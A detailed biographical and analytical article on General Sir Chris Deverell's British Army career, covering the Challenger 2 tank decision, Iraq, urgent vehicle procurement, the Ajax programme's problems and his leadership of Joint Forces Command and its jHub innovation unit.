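# General Sir Chris Deverell: British Army Career, Joint Forces Command and Later Advisory Work

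## Army training, regimental service and operational posts, 1979–2007

General Sir Chris Deverell is a retired British Army officer who served from 1979 to 2019. He began in tanks, later spent nearly a decade specifying and buying the Army's equipment, and finished as head of Joint Forces Command, which ran the intelligence, cyber and information systems that the Navy, Army and Air Force share. The people who use military equipment, the people who decide what to ask for and the people who sign the contracts mostly work in different organisations, and his career is of interest mainly because he worked in all of them. In evidence printed in the House of Lords International Relations and Defence Committee's *Defence concepts and capabilities* (2022), he listed his roles as user, requirement setter, fleet manager, programmer of the equipment budget and buyer.

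The Ministry of Defence (MoD) is the government department that runs the armed forces. Its Head Office in Whitehall sets policy, plans and budgets. Permanent Joint Headquarters, at Northwood on the edge of London, plans and controls operations overseas. Defence Equipment and Support (DE&S), the youngest of these bodies, buys and maintains equipment. Its magazine, *desider* (2010), dates the organisation's creation to 2 April 2007, the month Deverell returned to Whitehall to work on equipment.

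An Army officer starts as a second lieutenant and rises through lieutenant, captain, major, lieutenant colonel, colonel and brigadier to the three grades of general. In a tank regiment, a junior officer leads a troop of a few tanks, a major leads a squadron, and a lieutenant colonel commands the regiment of several hundred soldiers. A brigadier commands a brigade, which combines several regiments and infantry battalions with artillery and engineers. The regiment is also an officer's professional family, often for life. Deverell told the Lords committee that people would fight and die for the regimental system, but that it was about the worst way to organise an army that has to change.

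### Commission and regimental service

Deverell received his commission in the 2nd Royal Tank Regiment in 1979. He read philosophy, politics and economics at Mansfield College and graduated in 1982, according to the University of Oxford. In an interview with Richard Johnstone (2019) for Civil Service World as he retired, he said he had joined for the Army's university scholarship and meant to leave after the five years' service he owed in return. He would likely have moved to the civil service, which was something of a family tradition. But at the five-year point he was racing bobsleighs for the Army and then for Great Britain, and he stayed.

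His regiment's main role in those years was in the Cold War, on the Inner German Border between West and East Germany, where NATO expected any Soviet armoured attack. He also served in Northern Ireland, Belize and Cyprus. Between these tours, according to The Org's *Chris Deverell*, he studied at the Staff College, which trains officers for headquarters work, and at the Royal Military College of Science, and he took staff jobs in the MoD's Head Office. He held four such jobs over his whole career, according to his official biography, *General Sir Chris Deverell KCB MBE ADC Gen*. The first was in Land Systems Operational Requirements, the branch that specified what new Army equipment had to be able to do.

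### The tank comparison

In that branch, as a captain, Deverell worked on choosing a tank to replace the Army's ageing and unreliable Chieftain. In 2022 he told the Lords committee that his team had evaluated the French Leclerc, the American M1A2, the German Leopard and the British Challenger, and concluded that the Leopard best met the requirement. Britain bought the Challenger, for reasons he believed were not operational. He told the story as a warning about politicians getting too involved in procurement decisions. He was speaking some thirty years after the event and could not say for certain whether the work took place in the late 1980s or the early 1990s.

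Stuart Crawford, another tank officer, recalls the same ranking in *Challenger 2 the wrong tank for the British Army*. For two years from early 1987 he worked at the headquarters of the Royal Armoured Corps in Dorset, where he and his colleagues represented the crews who would use the new tank. They put the Leopard 2 first for its reliability, its mobility and its smoothbore gun, which could fire the same ammunition as the tanks of other NATO armies. The American Abrams came second because its gas turbine engine used so much fuel. They thought the Leclerc too risky. Challenger 2 came last of the main contenders because its predecessors had broken down so often and its rifled gun could not fire NATO ammunition. Word of a military preference for the Leopard also reached Parliament. Hansard (1991) records that the MP John Battle asked on 4 June whether military advisers had already recommended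 leasing the German tank. Alan Clark, the minister answering, replied that there was no such body as "our military advisers". He then agreed with a backbencher that "nobody could possibly relish the task of explaining to the House" the purchase of a German tank.

The government had leaned towards a British tank for some time. In December 1988 it offered Vickers, the British manufacturer, about $165 million to build a prototype. The Christian Science Monitor's *Britain can make its own tanks, thanks* reported the decision as a preference to buy British and keep the country's tank industry in business. Vickers had two years to pass three technical milestones while the MoD assessed the foreign tanks. The Tank Museum's *Replacing the Chieftain* includes a declassified note of a meeting at which the American ambassador pressed Margaret Thatcher, prime minister until 1990, to buy the Abrams, and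 even offered to have it built in Britain. Thatcher replied that the Americans did not buy British equipment and asked why Britain should buy theirs.

Cost supported the same conclusion. A September 1987 costing paper, also in the museum's archive, priced the programme at £1.15 billion for the existing Challenger, £1.7 billion for the Leopard 2, £2.1 billion for the Leclerc and £2.16 billion for the Abrams. The two versions of Challenger 2 that Vickers was offering were the second and third cheapest options, and the Leopard was the fifth.

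Ministers announced the choice of Challenger 2 on 21 June 1991 and gave several reasons for it (Hansard, 1991). Vickers had passed all its milestones. The Cold War was ending and the tank fleet was shrinking, and the Army would keep its existing Challenger 1s, so a British gun meant the whole fleet could use a single type of ammunition. Lord Reay, who repeated the statement in the Lords, added that the order, enough to replace two regiments of Chieftains, was too small to make much difference to compatibility with allies. The statement also welcomed the jobs at Vickers and its subcontractors and the prospect of exports. Another minister, Jonathan Aitken, later gave a longer list of reasons that included technical merit, risk, cost, logistics, employment and overseas sales (Hansard, 1994).

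Deverell's account of the ranking is well supported, but his account of the motive is less so. The government admitted that jobs and exports counted, but ammunition supply is an operational matter too. UK Defence Journal's *Challenger 2 the right tank for the British Army*, a reply to Crawford, fairly points out that the MoD at the time cared more about sharing ammunition with the British tanks already in service than with NATO's, and even asked whether a Leopard could carry a rifled gun. An officer could reasonably judge that the Leopard best met the written requirement, and a minister buying a small batch to serve beside several hundred Challengers could still reasonably choose a different tank. Neither statement shows how much the factory in Leeds influenced the minister's choice.

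Deverell had received his first honour six days before the announcement. The London Gazette (1991), the official journal of state appointments, lists "Captain Christopher Michael Deverell", Royal Tank Regiment, among the new Members of the Order of the British Empire (MBE) in its supplement of 15 June 1991. The biography on The Org dates the award to 1990, but the Gazette is the formal record and 1991 is correct. The entry has no citation, so there is no basis for linking the award to his tank work. He was still a captain that summer, which fits his memory of his rank when he compared the tanks.

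### The Defence Secretary's private office

He held another Head Office post in Army Plans, then served from 1997 to 2000 as an assistant private secretary to the Defence Secretary, first George Robertson and then Geoff Hoon. He was by then a lieutenant colonel. A minister's private office is a small team, mostly of civil servants, that controls what reaches the minister and passes decisions back to the department. The Defence Secretary's office traditionally includes a serving officer.

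Much of Deverell's job was explaining the department's papers to the secretary of state and the rest of the office. He told Johnstone that the department was often "awful" at advising ministers because it wrote to them in military language that only an expert could follow. He was also the office's link to the armed forces. Senior civil servants could have seen him as an irritating barrier between them and the minister, he recalled, but they treated him well and he learned a great deal. By his account, Robertson and Hoon both told him later that having a military person in the office, which was a tradition there, had been good for them as ministers.

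### The Joint Nuclear, Biological and Chemical Regiment

Deverell's first major command was the Joint Nuclear, Biological and Chemical Regiment, a new kind of unit that came out of the Strategic Defence Review, the Labour government's 1998 overhaul of the armed forces. The regiment formed at RAF Honington in Suffolk in April 1999 and was fully operational by that December, according to Hansard (2000). It combined Army and RAF personnel, and the 1st Royal Tank Regiment supplied the core of the Army contingent. A minister said in Hansard (2001) that its role was to reconnoitre and survey contaminated ground, detect and identify the agents on it, and decontaminate. Two squadrons of the Royal Yeomanry, a reserve regiment, supported it.

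His biographies do not date the command. He most likely held it between 2000, when he left the private office, and 2002, when he began a series of operational posts. If so, he was one of the regiment's earliest commanding officers. He was a tank officer, and this was his first command of a unit that belonged to more than one service.

### US Central Command and the invasion of Iraq

From 2002 Deverell was Deputy Assistant Chief of Staff for Land Operations at Permanent Joint Headquarters. He then became chief of staff to the senior British military adviser at US Central Command, the headquarters responsible for the Middle East. He served there in Florida and Qatar during the build-up to the March 2003 invasion of Iraq and the invasion itself.

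The adviser during the planning was Major General David Wilson, who later described the job to the Iraq Inquiry, the official British investigation of the war. *Inside US central command* (Iraq Inquiry Blogger, 2009), a Channel 4 account of the hearings, reported his testimony. When Wilson took up the post in April 2002, the "shutters were firmly down" and the Americans would not discuss Iraq with foreigners. That changed suddenly in late June, when the British saw a draft planning order, and from then on discussion was constant. The Americans welcomed British advice and the prospect of British troops. Wilson was less happy about the planning for after the war. The American office set up to run reconstruction had about 200 of the 500 staff it expected, too little money and no clear idea of its task.

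Other officers commanded the British forces. According to the Iraq Inquiry's *The invasion*, the chain of command ran from Admiral Sir Michael Boyce, the Chief of the Defence Staff, to Lieutenant General John Reith, who stayed in Britain and worked through Permanent Joint Headquarters, and then to Air Marshal Brian Burridge. Burridge was based beside Central Command in Qatar with a staff of about 240, and he had to ensure that British forces took on only missions that British commanders had approved. Deverell had therefore worked at the British end of this chain, in Northwood, before he went to the American headquarters at the other end. Neither account names him. The biographies establish the post he held, but not what he advised or how far the Americans listened.

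### 4th Armoured Brigade

Deverell took command of 4th Armoured Brigade in January 2005, when it was already in Iraq. According to Hansard (2004), the brigade had been due to take over from October 2004 as the lead British formation in Multinational Division (South-East), the British-led force responsible for four southern provinces. Deverell's area was Basra and Maysan. A ministerial statement that December listed the major British units in theatre as the brigade's headquarters, two cavalry regiments, an artillery regiment, an engineer regiment and three infantry battalions (Hansard, 2004).

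British troops in the south were there to keep order and rebuild. In the National Army Museum's general description of the campaign they set up bases, patrolled, manned checkpoints, repaired schools and re-established the local police. The early months of 2005 brought some particular demands:

- Iraq held elections for a transitional assembly in January, and ministers had reviewed British force levels with that vote in mind.
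- The Netherlands planned to withdraw its 1,400 troops from neighbouring Al Muthanna province in March, and Hansard (2005) has Britain working out with its allies how to provide security there afterwards.
- A new Iraqi Army division, the 10th, was forming at Basra Air Station. The Iraq Inquiry describes a plan under which the British brigade would act as its partner, with coalition battlegroups working alongside its brigades.

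Maysan was the most dangerous part of the area. Major General Riley, who commanded the multinational division, wrote in his final report that his "overriding concern" was the continuing roadside bomb attacks there. Patrols had begun to use Warriors, tracked armoured infantry vehicles, to watch over the more lightly protected Land Rovers. The Iraq Inquiry quotes this report alongside another, dated 10 June 2005, in which Riley asked for more training on the Land Rovers and other equipment bought urgently for the campaign.

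By then Deverell's brigade had probably gone home. The Imperial War Museums film *Vehicles of 4th Armoured Brigade Depart Basra in Convoy, 27 April 2005* shows its Land Rovers leaving the air station about six months after the brigade was due to take over. If he left at about the same time, he took command partway through the tour and led the brigade in Iraq for less than four months. His biographies mention the command but no particular operation or decision, and it would be wrong to credit or blame him personally for everything that happened in the two provinces that winter.

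Deverell spent the rest of his command in Germany, where the brigade was garrisoned at Osnabrück and Münster. In January 2006 the Defence Secretary, John Reid, announced that the brigade would leave. BBC News' *UK brigade returning from Germany* (2006) reported that it would convert from an armoured to a mechanised brigade and that its 4,400 troops would move to Catterick in North Yorkshire by 2009, ending a stay in Germany that had begun in 1981. Deverell also served as Deputy Assistant Chief of Staff (Operations/Commitments) in Headquarters Land Forces, the Army's own headquarters at home, though his official biography does not give the date. In April 2007 he returned to the MoD as Director of Equipment Capability (Ground Manoeuvre), where his responsibilities included protecting troops in Iraq and Afghanistan.

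## Buying and supporting the Army's equipment, 2007–2016

Deverell held four equipment posts in the nine years from April 2007. Together they covered almost the whole process of getting the Army a new vehicle.

### From requirement to vehicle

The process starts when the Army identifies a need, such as replacing a patrol vehicle that a roadside bomb can destroy. Staff in Head Office write a requirement, which lists what the new equipment has to do, and find money for it in the MoD's long-term equipment budget. Once senior officials have approved the business case, DE&S signs a contract with a supplier and oversees design, trials and production. The vehicle also needs a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that it is safe for its intended use. The Army then trains crews and distributes the vehicles to its units, while DE&S continues to buy spares and repairs, often for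 decades. A vague requirement can cause a contract dispute years later, which is roughly what happened with Ajax, a major armoured vehicle programme of the period.

As Director of Equipment Capability (Ground Manoeuvre), Deverell worked at the start of this route, setting requirements and planning the spending on them. In December 2008 he became a major general and moved to Headquarters Land Forces as Director General Logistics Support and Equipment, on the side that uses and looks after the equipment. He presumably means this job when he calls himself a former fleet manager. He joined DE&S in March 2011 as Director Materiel Strategy, according to his official biography, *General Sir Chris Deverell KCB MBE ADC Gen*, which does not explain the job title. "Materiel strategy" was the MoD's name at the time for its plans to reform DE&S, so he probably worked on those reforms rather than on any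 particular vehicle. In July 2012 he took charge of land equipment at DE&S.

### Urgent operational requirements

The ordinary route can take more than ten years, too long for troops in Iraq and Afghanistan, so urgent operational requirements provided a faster one. Commanders in the field described what they lacked, and Permanent Joint Headquarters decided whether the need was real. A Head Office directorate such as Deverell's worked out what might meet it. DE&S then bought the equipment, usually by adapting something already on the market. The Treasury paid for most of these purchases from its reserve, so the money did not have to come from the defence budget, which also funded submarines and aircraft.

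The best-known result was the Mastiff, a heavy six-wheeled patrol vehicle that the MoD adapted from the American Cougar. Its V-shaped hull protects its crew better against roadside bombs because the sloping sides push the blast outwards, as Think Defence's *Mastiff* explains. Ministers wanted it in Iraq by the end of 2006. Staff judged that even upgrading vehicles already in service would take too long, so they bought an existing design, using a list of ten key requirements to choose it.

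Deverell arrived a few months after that deadline. He told the House of Lords International Relations and Defence Committee that during his time as director "we spent over £1 billion" on protected vehicles, body armour, personal weapons and similar equipment, did it very quickly and saved many lives. He cited this as proof that the MoD can buy well when it cares about time.

The sum is believable. A notice in TED, the European Union's journal of public tenders, describes a fleet of about 2,200 protected vehicles, all bought by the MoD through separate urgent requirements. But Deverell gave the committee no breakdown, and buying on this scale went on long after he left the post in December 2008. Shephard Media's *UK MoD announces additional armoured vehicle UORs* reports a later order for 140 Jackal patrol vehicles and 28 Wolfhound trucks for Afghanistan. The claim about lives is harder to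 test. A soldier in a Mastiff was plainly better protected than one in a Land Rover, which supports the claim, but Deverell gave no figure, and any estimate would depend on a guess about how many patrols would otherwise have gone out in weaker vehicles.

The Iraq Inquiry's account of the same vehicles is much more critical of the MoD, though most of it concerns the years before Deverell took the post. In 1998 the Army's patrol vehicles were mainly ones it had bought for Northern Ireland, including the Snatch Land Rover, which it expected to retire in 2002. Staff drafted an urgent requirement for a replacement in January 2002, but after two workshops in 2003 they were still asking for more work on what the vehicle should be. The Inquiry concluded that the MoD had been slow to respond to roadside bombs, that it should not have tolerated the delay in providing better patrol vehicles, and that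 it was unclear who in the department was responsible for identifying such a gap. In early 2005 Deverell commanded a brigade that still used Land Rovers in Basra.

Shortages continued after he took over. The Inquiry describes a request for 26 more Mastiffs to reach the troops by 30 April 2008, when Iraq had 49 available. The order would meet the need in Iraq but leave Afghanistan short. Planners had expected to rely mainly on a lighter vehicle, the Vector, in Afghanistan, but now accepted that conditions there required a different vehicle. The procurement system delivered equipment quickly by its own standards during his tenure, but it was still catching up with the threat.

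It had to catch up partly because the ordinary route had produced so little. The National Audit Office, which audits government spending for Parliament, lists three armoured vehicle projects in *The cost-effective delivery of an armoured vehicle capability* (2011) that the MoD had cancelled or suspended since 1998, after spending £321 million on them. The last, which was meant to supply the Army with about 3,000 utility vehicles, stopped in December 2008, the month Deverell changed jobs. His £1 billion was needed partly because those projects had failed. He was entitled to be proud of the speed, but making an emergency purchase for one campaign is much easier than replacing a whole fleet.

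### Chief of Materiel (Land) and Quartermaster General

Deverell ran land equipment at DE&S from July 2012 until April 2016, and held the old Army title of Quartermaster General with the job. Other profiles date the appointment to May 2012 or to 2013. The May date seems to come from a list of appointments published in June 2011, so it may be the date the MoD originally planned. Johnstone also lists him as chief of materiel from 2012, which makes 2013 unlikely.

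Deverell's title of Quartermaster General is easily confused with Master-General of the Ordnance, a separate historic office. Quartermaster General is a supply and logistics title, while the other concerns guns and other weapons, but in modern times the MoD has attached both to senior equipment jobs. Major General Bill Moore was Master-General when the MoD announced the first Ajax contract in 2010, according to the MoD's *MOD signs contract for new armoured vehicle*. Sir Gary Coward preceded Deverell as Quartermaster General. There is no good evidence that Deverell ever held Moore's title.

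One of Deverell's larger tasks was to find a permanent place for the vehicles the MoD had bought urgently, some of them to meet requirements from his own former directorate. BATTLESPACE Updates' *FROM UOR TO CORE* reported in December 2013 that about 2,000 of them, including Mastiffs and Jackals, would join the core equipment programme. From then on, the MoD paid for their upkeep from the ordinary defence budget. It had bought each type separately, and the notice in TED shows that it later sought a single contractor to take over engineering support for most of them. Urgent buying normally creates this kind of work for the people who buy and support the equipment, as Deverell now did.

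In the 2015 New Year Honours, Deverell became a Knight Commander of the Order of the Bath (KCB), which made him Sir Chris. The honour usually goes to very senior officers and officials. The London Gazette published the list on 31 December 2014, about four months after DE&S signed the largest contract of his time there.

### The Ajax contract

That contract was for Ajax, then called Scout, a family of six tracked vehicles. The reconnaissance version carries a 40mm cannon, and the Ministry of Defence's *Ajax Noise and Vibration Review* lists the others as a troop carrier, a command vehicle, an engineer reconnaissance vehicle, a recovery vehicle and a repair vehicle. The vehicles were to replace light armour that the Army had originally planned to retire in 2014.

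Deverell told the Lords committee that he had been responsible for Ajax "at one point in the past". The table lists the main steps in the programme and the post he held at each. The dates come from the two National Audit Office reports, the manufacturer General Dynamics (2015), and the *Report of the Armoured Cavalry Programme (Ajax) Lessons Learned Review*, which the Defence Secretary commissioned from the barrister Clive Sheldon (2023).

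| Date | Step | Deverell's post |
|---|---|---|
| June 2008 | Specialist vehicle project begins | Director of Equipment Capability (Ground Manoeuvre) |
| 2010 | Contract to design and demonstrate the vehicle | Director General Logistics Support and Equipment |
| June 2014 | MoD approves the business case for manufacture | Chief of Materiel (Land) |
| September 2014 | Contract to build 589 vehicles | Chief of Materiel (Land) |
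| June 2015 | Extended support contract | Chief of Materiel (Land) |
| Late 2017 to December 2018 | MoD and General Dynamics renegotiate the contract | Commander of Joint Forces Command |
| July 2020 | Army misses the in-service date; trials team begins reporting injuries | Retired |

The Defence Secretary, Michael Fallon (2014), told Parliament that the build contract was worth £3.5 billion before VAT, that the first vehicles would arrive in 2017 and that a brigade would be ready to deploy from the end of 2020. The National Audit Office's *The Ajax programme* (2022) gives a larger figure, £5.522 billion, because it includes VAT, design and the first years of support. The Army had wanted 686 vehicles but accepted 589 because of budget pressure, knowing that the smaller fleet could restrict its training.

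Three features of the 2014 deal caused trouble later. The price was firm, so General Dynamics carried the risk of rising costs, which seemed to protect the taxpayer. The MoD also committed to production before trials of the design were finished. According to Sheldon, officials thought this was necessary to get the company to invest early, and they expected only a limited overlap between the two stages. The overlap grew from a planned three years and four months to seven years and nine months, and the factory was building vehicles while engineers were still changing the design. Finally, although the MoD had approved buying a modified off-the-shelf vehicle, it set about 1,200 requirements for each type, which in effect made Ajax a new vehicle. Some of those requirements may date from Deverell's time in the Ground Manoeuvre post, since the project began while he held it, but neither report names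 who wrote them.

The MoD set the in-service date of July 2020 at 50 per cent confidence, meaning it thought the programme was as likely to miss the date as to meet it.

### Delay, injuries and the position in 2026

By December 2021 the Army had received 26 vehicles and the MoD had paid £3.167 billion. The 15-month renegotiation settled several disputes but kept the old deadline. A scientist at the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the MoD's research agency, warned DE&S by letter in April 2018 that trials could be unsafe. Sheldon found that the warning was poorly followed up, and found no sign that the letter had reached the Army officer responsible for the programme. Crews began reporting injuries from noise and vibration in July 2020, more than four years after Deverell left DE&S, but the responsible officer did not hear of them until September.

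The MoD finally declared in November 2025 that Ajax had reached initial operating capability, the minimum at which it can usefully deploy. Later that month it stopped an exercise on Salisbury Plain after eight days because soldiers reported symptoms of noise and vibration injury. Felstead (2026), in *UK MoD to spend another £2.2 billion to fix Ajax*, counts 33 affected soldiers, while Markson (2026), in *‘Angry is an understatement’*, counts 35. Markson also reports that ministers withdrew the declaration in January 2026 and that the official in charge lost the role. In April the defence minister Luke Pollard (2026) told Parliament that Army investigators had attributed the symptoms to a combination of factors rather than a single cause.

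Deliveries have continued, and the MoD had accepted 227 vehicles by September 2026, according to the Greek report *Βρετανικό τεθωρακισμένο Ajax* (Καραϊωσηφίδης, 2026). On 30 November the MoD added £2.2 billion to the budget, taking the total above £8 billion, or more than £14 million a vehicle, according to *British Army’s Ajax cost now exceeds £14m per vehicle* (Thomas, 2026). Pollard said the new money would mainly pay for long-term support that the MoD had always planned, with some improvements to the vehicle, although headlines treated it as a repair bill. *UK adds £2.2bn to Ajax budget after safety review* (Fox and Lion, 2026) reports that limited training has resumed. In February ministers still expected the whole programme to reach full capability by the end of 2029, according to UK Defence Journal's *Ajax to reach full capability by 2029 if not scrapped*.

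### Deverell's explanation

The harshest criticism of the Army's Ajax programme came from the Public Accounts Committee, the House of Commons committee that examines value for money, in *Armoured Vehicles* (June 2022). Army Technology's *British Army's Ajax programme has gone badly wrong, says PAC* reported the committee's conclusion that the MoD was failing to deliver the surveillance and reconnaissance capability the Army needed. The committee's chair called the programme deeply flawed from the outset.

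Four months later a member of the Lords committee asked Deverell whether he agreed. He said that with hindsight "there are some things we should have done differently", but that he would have to think further about whether anyone could have seen them at the time. He attributed much of the trouble to the programme's length, because long programmes meet more risks and both the MoD and industry struggle to keep enough good people on them. He said that some contract terms had turned out badly, and that different terms might have exposed the problem earlier. He believed that the MoD had never had a clear standard for noise and vibration, and that its other armoured vehicles might have failed the same test. He also asked the committee to remember that the Army had been trying to replace its armour for 25 years.

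Independent work supports much of this. RUSI, a defence research institute in London, attributed the problems to more than 15 years of abandoned armoured vehicle projects, which had left both government and industry short of expertise. It held the Army, the MoD, the procurement body and the manufacturers partly to blame. The National Audit Office records the MoD's own view that the contract encouraged General Dynamics to put production milestones ahead of quality. This matches Deverell's view of the terms, but his own organisation negotiated them while he was head of its land side. He did not act alone, since the Army was the customer and others in the MoD had to approve the business case. Still, the decision to order 589 vehicles at a firm price before the trials were complete was made during his tenure, unlike the decisions about how to handle the injuries.

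His point about standards is weaker. There was real confusion over the contract, and the MoD and General Dynamics were still arguing in 2022 about whether the noise and vibration broke its terms. But the law limits workers' exposure to both, whatever a contract says, and the National Audit Office found that government scientists had been warning DE&S since 2014, when he was Chief of Materiel (Land), that Ajax might not comply. The auditors do not say whether the warnings reached him, and they describe an organisation that was slow to pass on bad news, so he may never have seen them.

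He left open whether people could have known in 2014, but there is at least a partial answer. The auditors had reported in 2011 that the MoD's approach to renewing its armoured vehicles was poor value for money, and the MoD's own planners gave the timetable an even chance of failing. People could have predicted the delay from this, but not the particular injuries.

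## Commander of Joint Forces Command, 2016–2019

Deverell left DE&S in April 2016 to lead Joint Forces Command (JFC) and was promoted to full general on taking the post. He also became an Aide-de-Camp General, an honorary appointment to the monarch held by a few very senior officers. Wikipedia's *Christopher Deverell* cites London Gazette notices of 5 April and 25 July 2016, so this appointment probably came either with the promotion or a few months later.

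### Why the command existed

JFC was only four years old. Liam Fox, then Defence Secretary, had ordered a review of the MoD's structure in August 2010, when the department was committed to far more spending than it could afford. Lord Levene, a former head of defence procurement, led the review. *Defence Reform* (Levene, Allen and colleagues, 2011) counted around 80 organisations that could be called "joint", meaning roughly that they served more than one armed service. Its main concern was intelligence, surveillance and communications, which every service needs and none regards as its main business. The services gave these a low priority or spent money on them without a common plan. Some joint bodies were "in effect, orphaned" and sat in the MoD's central budget because they had no place elsewhere.

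The review recommended leaving most shared work to a lead service acting on behalf of the others. A new command would take the capabilities that the services could not be expected to look after properly, though Levene and his colleagues warned against filling it with whatever did not fit elsewhere. They expected the new command to cost nothing extra.

The command opened on 2 April 2012. Joint Forces Command (2012) listed the organisations that joined it that day, including Permanent Joint Headquarters, the special forces directorate, Defence Intelligence, the military medical headquarters, a cyber operations group and the Defence Academy, which educates officers and officials. The command also took over the permanent bases in Gibraltar, Cyprus, the British Indian Ocean Territory and the South Atlantic. Information systems were not on the list, but they were part of the command by the time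 Deverell left, according to Forces News' *‘It’s a superb organisation’*.

JFC's commander formally ranked with the heads of the Navy, Army and Air Force. He sat with them on the Chiefs of Staff Committee, reported to the Chief of the Defence Staff, and answered to the MoD's top civil servant for his budget. Each service chief ran an institution with its own recruits, traditions and fighting units, whereas JFC borrowed its military staff from the three services, which kept full command of them. JFC handled administration and development for its two best-known parts, Permanent Joint Headquarters and the special forces. Both took their operational orders from the Chief of the Defence Staff, so Deverell did not direct Britain's overseas operations. Levene and his colleagues also wanted the commander to argue for shared capabilities that had stayed inside the services, where he could not give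 orders.

Deverell led about 22,000 people, including 6,700 civil servants, according to Johnstone. The command had announced a strength of around 30,000 at its launch, but that figure included forces then deployed on operations, mainly in Afghanistan, so the two totals are not directly comparable.

### The digital age and constant competition

Deverell told Johnstone that JFC existed to "enable, integrate and lead" the MoD's response to the digital age and to what he and his colleagues called an era of constant competition, in which Russia in particular tried to damage British interests without crossing the threshold of armed conflict.

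In *International Concept Development and Experimentation conference 2017*, Deverell (2017) told allied military planners at Wembley that his generation of officers had grown up with the idea of a First Hostile Act, an identifiable moment at which peace ended. He asked how anyone would know that it had not already happened, when cyber attacks and information operations were going on all the time. He also pointed out that a commander overseas is responsible for protecting his force, but that an enemy might reach it through a weakness in a computer system at home that the commander does not control. He concluded that information was turning from a support function into "the decisive battleground". The armed forces would still need firepower and armour, he said, but they were set up mainly to look for a physical advantage.

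In the same speech, he said that most defence departments were slow to adopt artificial intelligence and machine learning, autonomy, data analytics, behavioural science and simulation. Financial firms had used similar tools to change banking, under the label "fintech", and he wanted the armed forces to build an equivalent "Miltech". He said the military no longer led research and development, so it would have to find what private companies had already made.

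Joint Forces Command reported that Deverell met start-ups working on AI during a four-day trip to the American West Coast. Shield AI had a drone that could search a building while streaming video and mapping the interior. Pilot AI was adapting software that recognises people, vehicles and weapons to run on devices with little computing power, and Orbital Insight used software to interpret satellite images. Deverell also visited the Pentagon's innovation unit in Silicon Valley and agreed to post a liaison officer there.

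Deverell's claim that "all the tools" for competing with Russia were in JFC is too strong. Air Marshal Edward Stringer, who ran joint force development in the command from 2018, gave the House of Lords International Relations and Defence Committee the example of the campaign against Islamic State's propaganda and finances, which required several government departments.

The digital purpose was also far from being met. The Defence Innovation External Advisory Panel (2018), outsiders who reported to the Defence Secretary, found in April 2018 that the MoD's IT was slow, unreliable and very costly, and that the department was chronically short of people with computing and data skills. The panel wanted a separate cyber command with no responsibility for office IT, so that routine problems could not distract it. It did not blame JFC by name, and much of the trouble had built up over years, but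 information systems were part of Deverell's command.

### The results he named

When Forces News asked him to look back on his three years, Deverell said that JFC had brought the Joint Expeditionary Force, a British-led pool of high-readiness forces from northern European countries, to its full capability. He also cited the Standing Joint Force Headquarters, which can deploy at short notice to command an operation, and its part in Saif Sareea 3, a 2018 exercise in Oman that was Britain's largest for 17 years. Other developments he mentioned were the military rehabilitation centre's move from Headley Court in Surrey to Stanford Hall in Nottinghamshire, the opening of British bases in Oman and Bahrain, and new schools at the Defence Academy. He added that the command had stayed within its budget.

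He inherited a good deal of this. The expeditionary force already had six partner countries when Finland and Sweden joined in June 2017, and Deverell spoke of completing it. By his account, the new standing headquarters dated from his time, but its main parts were older. A Joint Force Headquarters and a joint logistics headquarters had been part of JFC since 2012, and both now come under the standing headquarters' commander. A rehabilitation hospital and two overseas bases take years to agree, design and build, so he very probably took over those projects and saw them finished.

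Deverell told Forces News that getting the parts of JFC to work together was a challenge because each was older than JFC itself. He thought they had achieved this, but gave no measure for judging it. Although he was an Army officer, he said that he could not act in the Army's interest in this post, and that he found it liberating to leave his "service baggage" behind.

### How the jHub worked

The jHub, an innovation unit, is the result that most clearly began with Deverell. Strategic Command's *Focus On* (2025) dates it to 2017. Deverell says on his website that he designed it and that it was the first innovation unit in the armed forces. It is hard to confirm that it was the first, because the other commands were setting up their own hubs at about the same time.

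His years in procurement had convinced him that the MoD needed a way to seize opportunities as well as meet requirements. People who write requirements, he told the Lords committee, have a terrible tendency to put down what they already have plus ten per cent. The jHub, a small team of military and civilian staff in the part of east London then called Tech City, worked in a different order:

1. **Search for an opportunity.** Staff looked for technology that was already on the market or close to it, and for military users with a problem it might solve. jHub (2018) listed six fields of interest: artificial intelligence, autonomy, data analytics, simulation, behavioural science and blockchain. The unit did no scientific research.
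2. **Assess it.** They asked whether users wanted the product, whether it would work and whether it made business sense. In the version of the process that Cyber & Specialist Operations Command, JFC's present-day successor, describes, a project first has to survive an internal pitch and then goes to a panel that can release money for a trial at once.
3. **Run a pilot.** The jHub paid for users and the supplier to try the product together and adjust it as they went. The target was to start within 30 working days. Pilots now usually last between one and six months.
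4. **Take it to the Innovation Committee.** Successful pilots went to Deverell and four senior colleagues: the directors of resources and capability, the chief of staff and the head of commercial. Each had an equal vote, according to ACOBA, the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments, which at the time vetted jobs taken by former ministers and senior officials.
5. **Fund wider use.** If the committee agreed, it provided money to bring the product into regular service. One of its approvals was a contract for Dataminr, an American company that Deverell later advised.

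The fourth step mattered most. A team with a good trial result often finds that nobody has set money aside for the next stage, and defence people call the gap between funded research or a successful demonstration and equipment in use the "valley of death". The jHub could take its result straight to the people who controlled the command's budget, at a meeting held every three months or sooner if necessary. Middleton, a trainee RAF pilot who had spent 16 months in the unit, thought this link to senior leaders set the jHub apart from other innovation hubs (*The jHub. Who?*, 2020).

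Joint Forces Command's *Innovation Charter* (2020) records the jHub's founding rules. The date is that of the copy on Deverell's website, but the text must be older because it describes the jHub as something still to be built. Under the charter, a project had to reach a demonstration within weeks or months. A group of senior leaders called "The Shepherds" would oversee the work, mainly by removing obstacles. An innovation would count as a success only once users had it, so a demonstration alone would not be enough.

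The charter did not require a project to have identified funding for its eventual delivery before it entered the process at Deverell's command. This conflicted with the advisory panel's advice that the MoD spend nothing on an innovation project unless a command or a user was willing to buy the product if it worked. The panel's rule would have prevented many pointless trials, but it would also have excluded the products the jHub was meant to find, which were those no budget holder had yet heard of. The Innovation Committee was a reasonable compromise, although it could commit only JFC's money, so a product that mainly helped the Army or the Navy would still have needed a buyer there.

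### The figures

Deverell told Johnstone that the jHub had delivered 12 projects to users in its first year and 27 in its second, with more on the way in the third. He said it took nine weeks on average to get a product into a pilot and ten months to reach a contract for new capability.

Ten months is more fairly compared with other purchases of small, finished products than with the purchase of a new vehicle, which takes much longer. Nine weeks is 50% longer than the unit's own target of 30 working days, or six weeks. It may still have been very good by the department's standards, and the panel complained in 2018 that approving some small innovation projects could cost more than the contract was worth.

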